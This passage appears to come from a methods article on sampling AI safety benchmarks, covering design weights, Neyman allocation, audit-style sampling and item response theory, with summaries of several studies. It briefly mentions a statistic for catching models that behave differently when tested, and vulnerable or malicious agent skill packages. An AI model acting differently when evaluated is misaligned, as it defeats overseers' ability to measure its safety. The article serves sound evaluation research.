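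A large design weight can also turn one human error into a headline. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, used a classification model to find Texas police crash reports that mention a pregnant person. A keyword search flagged 6,840 of about five million reports, and the model gave each of these a probability. Human readers then checked a sample drawn by that probability:

| Model's probability | Reports | Drawn for checking | Design weight |
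|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.30 | 1,467 | 25 | 58.7 |
| 0.30 to 0.95 | 292 | 60 | 4.9 |
| Above 0.95 | 5,081 | 100 | 50.8 |

They decided against drawing only 15 reports from the top group because each would have had a design weight above 300, and a single mislabelled report could have dominated the estimate of false positives. In the weighted sample, about 1,477 reports mentioned no pregnancy, and the model correctly rejected all of them. One false positive with a weight of 339 would have cut that success rate from 100% to 81%. With the 100 reports they drew instead, one false positive would cut it to about 97%. If the other two groups had stayed the same, the smaller design would have had an effective sample size of about 26 out of 100, compared with about 135 out of 185 for the design they used.

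Rafe and Das also faced the misleading standard error of zero. Their readers found no false positives among the 27 reports without a pregnancy, so resampling the data would have given a perfect score every time. Instead, they drew the score from a Beta distribution with parameters 27.5 and 0.5, which allows for errors that a sample of 27 could easily miss. An evaluator who finds no failures among a few severe items could do the same.

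### When weights can be multiplied

The third study shows that design weights can easily go wrong when a sample is stratified by more than one variable. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 31,132 "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that AI agents load for particular tasks. Their automated pipeline found vulnerabilities in 26.1% of them. They also drew a sample of 1,218 skills for closer study, and 38.7% of these were vulnerable. By design, half the sample came from each of two marketplaces, and 40% had bundled scripts. In the full dataset, one marketplace supplied 64.4% of the skills, and only 11.5% of all skills had scripts.

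To correct for this, they gave each skill one weight for its marketplace and another for whether it had scripts, each equal to the population share divided by the sample share, and multiplied the two. A skill without scripts from the larger marketplace got 1.29 × 1.48 = 1.91, and one with scripts from the smaller marketplace got 0.71 × 0.29 = 0.21. The weighted rate was 27.3%, close to the 26.1% for the full dataset.

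Multiplying the weights for the two attributes is valid if the attributes are independent in both the population and the sample. More generally, the ratio of each combination's actual frequency to the frequency expected under independence must be the same in both.

Suppose a benchmark of 1,000 items has 500 medical items, 90 of them severe, and 500 fraud items, 10 of them severe. An evaluator draws 100 items, 25 from each combination of topic and severity. The topic weights are both 1 and the weight for severe items is 10% / 50% = 0.2, so multiplying the topic and severity weights gives every severe item a weight of 0.2. The correct weights are 9% / 25% = 0.36 for severe medical items and 1% / 25% = 0.04 for severe fraud items. If a model fails every severe fraud item and nothing else, its true failure rate is 1%, but the multiplied weights give 5%. Checking the overall shares of medical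 and severe items would not expose the error, because the weighted sample still matches the benchmark on both.

Liu and colleagues report the overall shares for marketplaces and scripts but not for the combinations, so readers can't tell whether multiplying the weights was safe. Something else also seems to have affected the sample. In the full dataset, 40.6% of skills with scripts and 24.2% of those without were vulnerable. An otherwise random sample in which 40% of skills had scripts should have had a vulnerability rate of about 31%, well below the sample's 38.7%. The researchers say they oversampled rare types of vulnerability, which probably explains much of the difference. Neither weight corrects for that, so the close match between 27.3% and 26.1% is weaker support for the method than it seems.

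A benchmark evaluator can avoid the problem because the full list of items is on file. The evaluator can count the items in each combination of topic and tier and use N_h / n_h directly as the design weight, as Yang and colleagues did.

### Items with no chance of selection

Design weights cannot correct for items that had no chance of being sampled. The estimator divides by each item's inclusion probability, which is zero for these items, so the proof that it is unbiased covers only the remaining items.

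When the evaluator of the made-up benchmark cannot run five of the ten severe items, a random draw from the other 995, which have a total weight of 2,300, gives an unbiased estimate of the failed weight among those 995 only. To turn that estimate into a failure rate for the whole benchmark, the evaluator has to assume something about the missing five. Dividing by 2,800, the weight of the full benchmark, assumes that all five pass, while dividing by 2,300 assumes that they fail at the same weighted rate as the rest. No evidence supports either assumption, so it is more honest to report the range of rates that the missing items allow.

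Liu and colleagues excluded 7,353 skills, 17.3% of those they first collected, because the repositories had been deleted. They suspect that malicious skills were more likely than others to disappear, which would make their figures for the most severe vulnerabilities too low. Weighting the surviving skills by marketplace and scripts does not correct for these missing skills.

Rafe and Das closed a similar gap by extending the sampling plan. Their keyword search left more than 99.8% of the reports unflagged, and sampling only flagged reports would have given the rest no chance of selection. So they ran the model on a random sample of 499,306 unflagged reports. It picked out 45, of which human readers could reach a decision on 42 and confirmed 14. Scaling this result up to all the unflagged reports gives about 148 missed cases, which are included in the final estimate of 5,467.

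The researchers could not sample pregnancies that police officers did not record. Birth statistics suggest that the police reports mention only about 3% of the pregnant drivers involved in crashes, and the researchers could estimate this gap only with data from outside the reports.

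## The case for testing more of the severe items

Design weights can correct for almost any sampling plan, so an evaluator who uses them can choose the plan whose estimate varies least. For a weighted failure rate, that usually means testing a much larger share of the severe items than of the mild ones, because an error on one untested item of weight 100 shifts the estimate as much as errors in the same direction on a hundred items of weight 1.

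To do this, the evaluator uses the severity tiers as strata and sets a separate sampling rate for each.

### Where one more test helps most

Let tier h have N_h items of severity weight w_h, and let the evaluator test n_h of them at random. Let S_h be the standard deviation of the tier's results, counting a failure as 1 and a pass as 0. If a share p_h of the items fail, S_h is roughly the square root of p_h(1 − p_h). The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the total failed weight then has this variance:

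> variance = sum of (N_h × w_h × S_h)² / n_h − sum of N_h × w_h² × S_h²

The second sum doesn't contain n_h, so the evaluator can only reduce the first. Testing one more item from tier h reduces it by

> (N_h × w_h × S_h)² / (n_h × (n_h + 1))

The best use of the next test is therefore in the tier where this number is largest. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, prove that choosing each test this way, one at a time, gives the best possible allocation for every budget. As the tests accumulate, the reductions in the different tiers become about equal, which happens when n_h is proportional to N_h × w_h × S_h:

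> n_h = n × (N_h × w_h × S_h) / (sum of N_h × w_h × S_h over all tiers)

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after the 1934 paper that also defined a representative method for the field. It reduces to proportional allocation when every tier has the same weight and standard deviation.

### One hundred items, chosen by severity

If a model fails 10% of the items in every tier of the made-up benchmark, S_h is 0.3 in each tier. N_h × w_h × S_h is then 270 for both the mild and moderate tiers and 300 for the severe tier. With 100 tests, the formula allocates 32 each to the mild and moderate tiers and 36 to the severe tier.

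Only ten severe items exist, so the evaluator tests all of them (a take-all stratum) and splits the other 90 tests by the same formula, giving 45 mild and 45 moderate items. This subset holds 1,495 of the 2,800 units of weight, or 53%. The severe tier no longer contributes sampling error, and the standard error of the weighted failure rate is about 1.7 percentage points, compared with about 11 for a subset that matches the tiers by count. A count-matched subset would need roughly 800 of the 1,000 items to match that precision.

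| Mild | Moderate | Severe | Weight share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 9 | 1 | 10% | 11 points |
| 60 | 30 | 10 | 49% | 1.9 points |
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 53% | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 80 | 10 | 65% | 3.1 points |
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 68% | cannot be estimated |

Most of the gain comes from testing the severe items. Testing the tenth severe item reduces the variance of the estimated failed weight by 1,000, while testing a 46th mild item would reduce it by only 35. Once the subset includes all ten severe items, the split between mild and moderate matters much less, and a subset of 60, 30 and 10 is nearly as good as the best one.

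Testing a higher share of the weight isn't always better. A subset of 100 items can hold at most 68% of the weight, but that subset includes no mild items, so the weighted failure rate could lie anywhere within a 32-point range.

For the model that fails only the ten severe items, 35% of topic-matched draws give an estimate of zero, while every draw of the 45/45/10 subset gives the correct 36%. The subset's estimate is less exact for the model that fails only ten mild items, because about 60% of draws include none of them. But that model's true rate is 0.4%, and a draw that includes one of the ten gives 0.7%, so the error is rarely large enough to matter.

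The evaluator can also keep topics matched by taking ten items from each. Each topic supplies its one severe item plus nine others, with five mild and four moderate in half the topics and four mild and five moderate in the rest. If the evaluator picks at random which topics get five mild items, each mild item keeps its 1-in-20 chance of selection and each moderate item its 1-in-2 chance.

The subset also doesn't depend much on the exact severity weight. Under the formula, evaluators test all ten severe items as long as each weighs more than 20, so those who prefer a weight of 30, 100 or 1,000 would all test the same numbers from each tier, though they would report different failure rates. The expected failure rate of the severe tier matters even less. With a weight of 100, evaluators would test all ten severe items unless they expected fewer than about 0.4% of them to fail.

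When items differ in cost, the rule given by Morikawa and colleagues divides each stratum's product by the square root of its cost per item. Suppose a severe item costs five times as much to run as a mild or moderate one, and the budget would pay for 100 of the cheaper items. Testing all ten severe items uses half the budget and leaves enough for 25 mild and 25 moderate items. The standard error rises to 2.5 points, but this is still the best allocation, so dropping severe items to save money at these prices would make the estimate worse.

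The severity-based subset is less precise for the ordinary failure rate, which counts every item once. At a 10% failure rate, its standard error is 3.9 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for a proportional subset. An evaluator who wants to publish both the ordinary and the severity-weighted rate has to decide which to estimate more precisely.

### Drawing in proportion to weight

Some benchmarks don't have neat tiers. If physicians have scored every item from 1 to 100, the evaluator can give each item its own inclusion probability, in proportion to its weight. Survey statisticians have used this method, sampling with probability proportional to size, since the 1940s. With W for the total severity weight:

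> inclusion probability of item i = n × w_i / W

For a severe item in the made-up benchmark, the formula gives 100 × 100 / 2,800, or 3.6, but a probability can't exceed 1. So the evaluator includes all ten severe items and applies the formula to the remaining 90 places and 1,800 units of weight. Each moderate item then has a probability of 0.5 and each mild item 0.05, which again gives 45 of each on average. The two methods agree whenever all tiers have the same S_h, because N_h × w_h is the tier's total weight.

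The estimated failed weight is easy to calculate because every failure outside the severe tier adds 20 to it. A tested moderate item has a combined weight of 10 / 0.5 = 20, and a tested mild item has a combined weight of 1 / 0.05 = 20.

Auditors do this routinely, with dollars in place of severity. They call it monetary-unit sampling, and they use it to check whether a balance in the accounts is overstated. Take a company that records $500,000 owed by its customers:

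1. The auditor checks that the list of debts adds up to the balance in the accounts.
2. The auditor sets the sample size from the total value, the confidence level, the largest error they could tolerate and the error they expect. Suppose it is 100.
3. Dividing $500,000 by 100 gives a sampling interval of $5,000.
4. The auditor picks a random dollar among the first 5,000 on the list, then marks every 5,000th dollar after it.
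5. The auditor examines each debt that contains a marked dollar. A $1,000 debt has a 1-in-5 chance of containing one, and a debt of $5,000 or more is certain to.
6. If a $1,000 debt should have been $800, it is overstated by 20%. The auditor treats the whole $5,000 interval as overstated by 20% and adds $1,000 to the estimated error. For a debt larger than the interval, the auditor adds only the actual error.

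Step 6 is equivalent to the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which divides an error of $200 by an inclusion probability of 0.2 and also gives $1,000. To apply the procedure to the made-up benchmark, the evaluator sets aside the ten severe items, lists the other 990 with their weights and marks every 20th unit of weight.

Official guidance for auditors supports testing more of the high-value items. GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, prescribes monetary-unit sampling in its *Financial Audit Manual* when the recorded amounts are known and the auditor expects little error in total. The manual also describes what are in effect take-all strata, with an example in which the auditor examines every inventory item above $10 million and samples the rest. FRC's *ISA (UK) 530 (Updated May 2022)* (2022), a standard from the UK's audit regulator, gives the example of a balance in which 20% of the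 items hold 90% of the value. An auditor who samples only those items can draw a conclusion about the 90%, but needs other evidence about the remaining 10% unless it is too small to matter.

Two of GAO's rules would be useful to benchmark evaluators. If the auditor can't examine a selected item by any suitable method, the item counts as an error. An evaluator who followed this rule would count a severe item as failed when it wouldn't run, instead of quietly replacing it. GAO also forbids auditors to project results from hand-picked items to the rest of the balance. When it adds up the possible error in a set of accounts, it assumes that every untested amount is entirely overstated.

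A severe item that someone has labelled mild has little chance of selection when tests favour items labelled severe. Monetary-unit sampling in auditing has the same weakness. A debt recorded at far less than its true value is unlikely to be selected, so GAO recommends the method mainly for finding overstatements.

Election auditors apply the same idea to vote counts. They recount a sample of precincts or other units by hand, and can choose them in proportion to the largest change that an error in each unit could make to the winning margin. According to *Checking election outcome accuracy Post-election audit sampling* (2009), this reduces the number of units they need to check. The paper also has a formula for how many units an auditor must draw from N to have a probability P of catching at least one of C corrupt counts:

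> sample size = N × (1 − (1 − P)^(1/C))

With N = 1,000, C = 10 and P = 0.95, an evaluator who gave every item in the made-up benchmark the same chance of being selected would need to test about 259 items to be 95% sure of including at least one severe item.

More recent work lets auditors decide the sample size as they go. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, estimate the fraction of a total sum of money that is misstated, which is the weighted failure rate with money in place of severity. They update a confidence interval after each transaction, and it stays valid however often the auditor checks it, so the auditor can stop as soon as it is narrow enough. Predictions about which transactions are misstated can also guide the selection if they are accurate enough.

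### Failure costs in software testing

Software engineers have used the cost of failures to choose tests since at least the 1990s. Elaine Weyuker's *Using Failure Cost Information for Testing and Reliability Assessment* (1996) dealt with load tests, which check how a system behaves under heavy traffic. Earlier methods chose tests by how likely the system was to be in each state during normal use. Weyuker also took into account the cost of a failure in that state, and added this cost to a measure of reliability.

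Suppose a telephone exchange spends 20% of its time in a state where a failure would delay some bills, with a severity of 10, and 1% in a state where a failure would drop emergency calls, with a severity of 1,000. Ranking the states by time alone puts the billing state first. Multiplying time by severity gives 2 for the billing state and 10 for the emergency state, so the emergency state comes first.

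Weyuker's products include how often a situation arises, which severity weights leave out. An evaluator with usage data can replace w_h in Neyman's formula with severity times frequency. A very severe item that users almost never trigger might then no longer need to be selected with certainty.

### When the guesses about variance are wrong

Neyman's formula needs S_h, which depends on how often the model fails, and the evaluator is running the test to find that out. The evaluator therefore has to estimate S_h from an earlier version of the model, a small pilot or another model's predictions, and a bad estimate can cancel the benefit of using the formula.

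*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) showed this with image classifiers. The researchers grouped images into ten strata by how likely the classifier was to be right, then estimated its accuracy from a small number of labelled images. Proportional allocation never did worse than a simple random draw, but Neyman allocation sometimes did, because they had to estimate each stratum's standard deviation from predicted accuracy. On one dataset, Neyman allocation assigned too few labels to images that the classifier seemed almost certain to get right, even though the classifier's results on those images varied considerably.

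When a stronger model supplied better-calibrated predictions, Neyman allocation always matched or beat simple random sampling, and on some tasks its mean squared error was less than a tenth as large. Fogliato and colleagues still recommend proportional allocation as the default.

I don't think that recommendation carries over to benchmarks with unequal severity. The images it was based on all counted equally, so Neyman allocation could improve on proportional allocation only through the guesses of S_h. In the made-up benchmark, most of the benefit comes from severity weights the evaluator already has. Those weights differ by a factor of 100, while S_h differs by a factor of only about five between failure rates of 1% and 50%.

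Suppose the evaluator expects mild items to fail 0.1% of the time when they fail 10% of the time, and guesses the other failure rates correctly. The formula then gives 9 mild items, 81 moderate and 10 severe. The standard error is 3.2 points, which is nearly twice the best possible but still far below the 11 points for the count-matched subset.

Setting S_h to zero is dangerous because the formula then assigns no more tests to that tier. An evaluator might do this for the severe tier after a pilot of three items finds no failures. A safer default is to assume the same S_h for every tier, which means sampling in proportion to weight.

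Morikawa and colleagues' algorithm, TS-Neyman, learns the variances during the test. It starts with at least two items from each stratum. Before each further test, it draws a plausible variance for every stratum from a probability distribution based on the results so far, then picks the stratum where one more test would help most if those variances were correct. A stratum with few results has a wide distribution, so the algorithm sometimes draws a high variance for it and tests another of its items, even if the first two passed.

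In a simulated pool of 100,000 items with error rates from 2% to 35% across five strata, TS-Neyman's squared error stayed within about 15% of the ideal, meaning the error an evaluator would get by knowing the true variances. A rule that used only the variances observed so far had squared errors 5 to 79 times the ideal. Two items from a stratum with a 2% error rate will both pass 96% of the time, which makes the stratum appear to have no variance. Equal allocation, which doesn't use variance estimates, had a squared error only 36% to 49% above the ideal, so ignoring the variances is much safer than relying on estimates from a handful of results.

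The results were similar when the researchers replayed a classifier's errors on real online comments. With 2,000 labels to assign, the ideal allocation gave 703 to the comments on which the classifier was least confident. TS-Neyman gave them 695, and the rule that relied on early results gave them 1,506.

TS-Neyman needs each result before it can choose the next item, which is awkward if a physician grades the answers in weekly batches. Its main tests also used budgets too small to exhaust any stratum, so they don't show how well it handles ten severe items that the evaluator would test in full anyway. Morikawa and colleagues warn that any method that minimises the error of a single average may assign very few tests to groups with low weight or low variance, even when those groups matter for other reasons. They advise setting a minimum number of tests for each stratum.

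### Finding failures is a different aim

An evaluator may want to find as many serious failures as possible so that developers can fix them. This goal also favours severe items, but it leads to a different subset, because the best items for finding failures are those the model is most likely to fail, while the best for estimating a rate are those whose results are hardest to predict. Testing an item the model is certain to fail turns up a failure but adds nothing to the estimate.

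Suppose two strata have the same number of items and the same severity weight, but the model fails 95% of items in the first and 50% in the second. Someone looking for failures would run every test in the first. Neyman's formula would assign more than twice as many tests to the second, because its standard deviation is 0.5, compared with 0.22 for the first.

*Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) shows how choosing test items to find failures affects the results. Hüger started with 1,000 images from a car's front camera and a program that detects pedestrians. He defined six risky conditions, such as night, glare and pedestrians partly hidden by vehicles, and gave each a weight for severity, frequency, difficulty of detection and the danger of trusting the detector too much. Each image's score was the sum of the weights for the conditions it met. He then tested the detector on the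 200 highest-scoring images and on 200 drawn at random.

In the high-scoring set, 98.5% of the images revealed a critical failure, compared with 34.0% of the random set. The difference arises mainly because the selection left out images that, by definition, could not show a critical failure. Hüger counted a missed pedestrian as a critical failure only if the image met at least one of the risky conditions, and 634 of the 1,000 images met none. A random sample of 200 would contain about 73 images that met at least one. The random set had 68 critical failures, so the detector probably missed someone in over 90% of that set's risky images too.

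By another measure from the same test, however, the detector looked better on the riskier images. It missed 87.3% of the pedestrians in the high-scoring set, compared with 95.5% in the random set. Neither figure from the high-scoring set is an estimate for all 1,000 images. Hüger says this too, and describes his figures as a measure of what the audit found.

Design weights couldn't correct this, because the 200 highest-scoring images had an inclusion probability of 1 and the other 800 had zero. Ranking by score also left one risky condition, glare, out of the final set, although three of the 1,000 images had it. An image with glare and nothing else scored 0.11, while the 249 images with small or distant pedestrians scored at least 0.15, more than enough to fill the 200 places. Hüger suggests adding quotas for each condition and a random comparison sample in future work.

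## The case for choosing items that reproduce full-benchmark scores

A developer who has run dozens of earlier models on a whole benchmark has a record of which items each model passed and failed. These records are usually repetitive. If the same models always fail items 12, 40 and 311, the developer can test a new model on one of the three and make a good guess at the other two. Many researchers who work on efficient evaluation would therefore use these records to choose items. They consider a subset good if it reproduces models' full-benchmark scores, or at least ranks the models in the same order.

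Evaluators can test how well a subset reproduces full-benchmark scores. They can set aside some of the past models, choose items using the rest, and measure how far the subset's predictions are from the full scores of the models set aside. Counting the items in each topic does not measure this error.

### Anchor items

The best-known version dates from 2024, when Maia Polo and colleagues built small versions of MMLU and several other benchmarks. In one of their methods, each item gets a row of ones and zeros that shows which past models answered it correctly. A clustering algorithm sorts the rows into groups, one for each item the evaluator can afford to run. The item closest to the centre of a group becomes its anchor item, and its result stands in for the whole group:

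> estimated failure rate = sum of v_k × y_k over the anchor items
>
> v_k = number of items in group k / N

Here y_k is 1 if the new model fails anchor k and 0 if it passes. If three groups contain 50%, 30% and 20% of the items, and a model fails only the third group's anchor, its estimated failure rate is 20%.

Like a design weight, the anchor weight v_k reflects how many items a tested item represents. But a design weight comes from a random draw that the evaluator controls, so the estimate is right on average whatever the model does. An anchor weight works only if the items that the old models passed or failed together are also items that the new model passes or fails together.

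That assumption can fail. Maia Polo and colleagues found that anchors chosen from raw results were less accurate for 40 models specialised in fields such as code, biology and finance. They also expect larger errors for a model that answers complicated questions correctly but fails simple ones. On a safety benchmark, such a model could handle subtle requests well but recommend a lethal dose.

### Item response theory

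Anchors held up much better on the specialised models when the researchers grouped items by their parameters in item response theory (IRT), the statistical theory behind exams such as the GRE. In its common two-parameter form, IRT gives each model an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a. The difficulty is the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing the item. The discrimination is how sharply that chance rises around b, and so how well the item separates models just above that ability from models just below it:

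> P = chance of passing = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b)))

On a safety benchmark, a model passes by responding safely, and a difficult item is one that only the safest models pass. The evaluator estimates all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together from the past results, and can then calculate how much an item would reveal about a model's ability:

> information = a² × P × (1 − P)

An item with a = 2 gives 1 unit of information about a model that has an even chance of passing it. For a model with a 98% chance of passing, it gives about 0.08 units, so the evaluator would need about 13 such items to learn as much.

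An evaluator can build a fixed test from items that are informative across the whole range of abilities and give it to every model. In adaptive testing, different models get different items, because a program picks the most informative item for its current estimate of a model's ability, runs it, updates the estimate and repeats.

IRT can also predict results for the items that the evaluator didn't run. One of Maia Polo and colleagues' estimators adds these predictions to the observed results. It is similar to the model-assisted estimator but has no correction term, so the score includes any errors in the predictions.

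### Two trials on safety benchmarks

The largest trial on safety benchmarks is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which came partly from the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers ran up to 192 language models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in all. The benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless requests that look harmful, and tell the truth. The researchers chose items using three quarters of the models and tested the subsets on the other quarter, repeating this for 20 random splits. They compared the results with random subsets that had the same number of items from each benchmark, so the trial directly compares item response theory (IRT) with stratified sampling.

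They found that most of the differences between models came down to three abilities, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. They built a fixed test of 25 items for each:

| Ability | Error, fixed test | Error, random | Rank correlation, fixed test | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
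| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

A rank correlation of 1 means the subset ranks the models in the same order as the full set, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The fixed tests did better throughout, though the difference was tiny for contextual harm.

Adaptive testing helped most with very few items. On three of the benchmarks, ten adaptively chosen items gave 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 25 items the advantage fell to between 4% and 21%, and with 50, random subsets matched or beat adaptive testing on five of the eight benchmarks. For a combined score over all eight, the two methods converged beyond 100 items. On this evidence, an evaluator who can run 100 items would gain little accuracy from IRT.

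Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, looked mainly at ranking. They tested six benchmarks, each time holding out ten models, and recorded how many adaptive items it took to reach a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark:

| Benchmark | Items in full | Items run | Adaptive | Best-performing IRT fixed subset | Random |
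|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Adaptive testing's six-item result on AIR-Bench, which has 5,694 items, did not carry over to every benchmark. Random selection did just as well on HarmBench, and on SafetyBench it reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while adaptive testing never reached that level. Even on AIR-Bench, random subsets had nearly caught up by about 50 items. Spagliardi and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of highly discriminating items, which IRT soon uses up.

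AIR-Bench includes graded severity judgements, but Spagliardi and colleagues reduced them to safe or unsafe to fit the two-parameter model. They list the loss of severity information as a limitation. Neither study weights items by severity, so severe and minor failures count equally in the scores and rankings that their subsets reproduce.

### Items that almost every model passes

The term P × (1 − P) in the information formula is largest when a model is as likely to pass as to fail, so an item that nearly every model passes, or nearly every model fails, does little to rank them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed unanswered items and items on which every model had the same result, leaving 5,067. Spagliardi and colleagues removed items with almost no variation. Both teams were right to remove these items for the purpose of ranking those models.

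But an item can be useless for ranking models and still carry a lot of weight. Suppose that in the made-up benchmark, 98 of 100 past models pass each severe item, perhaps because developers train hardest against the worst outcomes, and half pass a typical mild item. If the items discriminate equally well, a typical mild item is about 13 times as informative as a severe one. An evaluator who picks the 100 most informative items could easily pick no severe ones. Such a selection would miss them every time it was used, whereas a topic-matched random draw misses them all 35% of the time.

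A new model that does well on the mild items would get a high ability estimate, so IRT would predict that it passes the severe items too. If it fails all ten, the prediction is wrong on items that carry 36% of the total weight. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe a statistic that flags models that fail easy items while passing hard ones, and they use it to catch models that behave differently when tested. The statistic could also flag this model, but only if the evaluator ran some of the easy items.

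The same thing happens when almost every model fails an item. If all past models fail the ten severe items, leaving those items out doesn't change the ranking, but it removes 36 percentage points from every model's weighted failure rate. A developer choosing between two versions of a model may need only the ranking, but someone deciding whether either version is safe enough to release needs to know about those 36 points.

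The conflict is clearest in a rule from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), which is to run a new agent only on tasks that 30% to 70% of past agents have solved. The rule needs no clustering or fitted model. At a pass rate P of 30% or 70%, the variance of pass/fail scores, P × (1 − P), is still 84% of its maximum. Ndzomga tried the rule on eight agent benchmarks, one of which had too few tasks in the range. On the other seven, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. The rank correlation with the full benchmark averaged 0.94 and was 0.87 at worst, compared with 0.54 for the worst random subset.

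Predicting the scores themselves was harder. With the best selection methods, predictions explained 90% of the variation in full scores when Ndzomga held out one agent at a time, but only 65% when the held-out agents ran on an unfamiliar scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools). Ndzomga therefore advises reporting rankings instead of raw scores, and says the rule is unsuitable for absolute claims about what an agent can do.

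In the made-up benchmark, a severe item with a 98% pass rate would have no chance of selection under this rule. A subset of 100 items with no severe ones could hold at most 33% of the weight, with 90 moderate and 10 mild items. Design weights couldn't correct for the missing tier.

Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, adapted the rule to a fixed budget by taking the 20% of tasks with pass rates closest to 50%. These subsets had larger errors in the raw success rate than random subsets on eight of ten agent benchmarks, and revealed fewer failures on eight of the ten. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks, the median error was 20.4 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for random subsets. These results don't test ranking, but they support Ndzomga's warning against using raw scores from such a subset.

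Past results don't always help much, even when the aim is to match scores. In the same study, the method with the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks used no past results. It sorted tasks into categories by features such as domain and length, then took one from each category in turn. *Random Is Almost Enough* (2026) reports that BestRand, a method based on random subsets, performed best when researchers had results from only a few past models and was comparable to the strongest alternatives when they had results from hundreds or thousands. In their study of software agents, Ayyad and colleagues found that a fixed selection based only on past outcomes did worse than random draws once the subset reached 20% of the items.

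### Putting severity weights into the target

The target score in this approach can be weighted. Maia Polo and colleagues used a weighted average to make each category count equally when categories had different numbers of items. An evaluator can likewise weight items by severity and choose a subset that reproduces the weighted failure rate.

For anchor items, this means replacing each group's share of the items with its share of the severity weight:

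> v_k = W(group k) / W(benchmark)

The clustering algorithm may also put the ten severe items in a group with 300 mild ones because nearly every past model passes them all. The anchor will then probably be a mild item. The new formula gives that anchor a large weight, but a model's result on it is still weak evidence about how the model handles lethal doses. Clustering the items within each severity tier separately avoids this.

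An evaluator who selects items by how much past models' results vary can multiply that variation by the square of the severity weight. For item i, with a share p_i of past models passing:

> variance of the item's contribution to the failed weight = w_i² × p_i × (1 − p_i)

A severe item with a 98% pass rate now scores 10,000 × 0.0196 = 196 and a mild item with a 50% pass rate scores 0.25, so severe items move from the bottom of the list to the top.

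But if every past model passed the severe item, its score is zero under any severity weight. The evaluator can avoid this by assuming a small failure rate, as Rafe and Das did when they found no errors. Adding half a failure and half a pass to 100 passes gives a failure rate of about 0.5%, so the severe item scores about 49, which is still nearly 200 times the mild item's score.

A more general approach is to write down how much the subset's scores may differ from the full scores, and search for the subset with the smallest difference. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) does this for a benchmark of 350 coding problems. Its 80-item version has ten problems from each of eight groups of programming languages, with quotas for difficulty. The search minimises the total difference between the subset's success rates and the full set's, over 21 sets of past results in each language group. It also adds a penalty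 when the subset reverses the order of two systems whose full success rates differ by more than five percentage points, or makes the gap between them too small. An evaluator could keep this procedure and substitute weighted failure rates:

> mismatch = sum over past models of |weighted failure rate on the subset − weighted failure rate on the benchmark|

Matching past models on this target can still leave most of the severe weight untested. Of the two models from the start, one fails ten mild items and the other fails all ten severe items. A subset of 90 mild, 9 moderate and 1 severe item can reproduce their weighted failure rates of 0.4% and 36% exactly, if it includes one of the mild items that the first model fails. One severe item is enough to match both rates because each model either passes all the severe items or fails all of them. But if a new model fails five of the ten severe items,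 its true rate is 18%, and the subset gives either 0% or 36%.

The evaluator can combine this approach with a take-all stratum by running all ten severe items and filling the other 90 places with the items that best predict the rest of the score. A wrong prediction can then affect only the remaining 64% of the weight.

Choosing the target is a value judgement even when severity isn't a factor. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models with high scores on two benchmarks of harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless requests. A plain average over several benchmarks counts similar behaviours more than once, and a model can raise its average by refusing indiscriminately. The researchers want evaluators to justify the weights in any combined score.

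### A selector designed to preserve risk

In *MemRiskBench*, Jiang, Yuan and Li (2026) make the closest published attempt to include risk in the target. Their benchmark has 120 scripted episodes that test how AI agents use stored memories, with 24 episodes for each of five risks: relying on outdated facts, resolving conflicting facts wrongly, leaking one user's information to another, reusing revoked memories, and forgetting a constraint. They ran five models, all with under 8 billion parameters.

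Their selector starts with no episodes and repeatedly adds the one that most improves this total:

> rank correlation + share of risk types covered + share of high-risk models detected

A model counts as high-risk if its pass rate is among the lowest two of the five. With subsets of 20%, or 24 episodes, the results were:

| Method | Rank correlation | Share of failures included | Risk types covered | High-risk detection |
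|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.733 | 20% | 94% | 0.600 |
| Stratified by risk type | 0.698 | 18% | 100% | 0.345 |
| Most disagreement between models | 0.975 | 29% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Tailored selector | 0.975 | 32% | 100% | 1.0 |

The stratified subsets covered every risk type but detected only about a third of the high-risk models on average. They included 18% of the failures, close to the 20% expected from a 20% sample chosen without using past results. The tailored selector included 32% of the failures and detected both high-risk models. But choosing the episodes on which the models disagreed most did almost as well, so the selector's risk terms seem to have added little.

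The selector's perfect detection score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Jiang and colleagues chose the subset to detect the high-risk models among these five, then tested it on the same five. They did leave out the model whose rank they were checking when they calculated how well an episode separates models, but the overall target still came from the same five.

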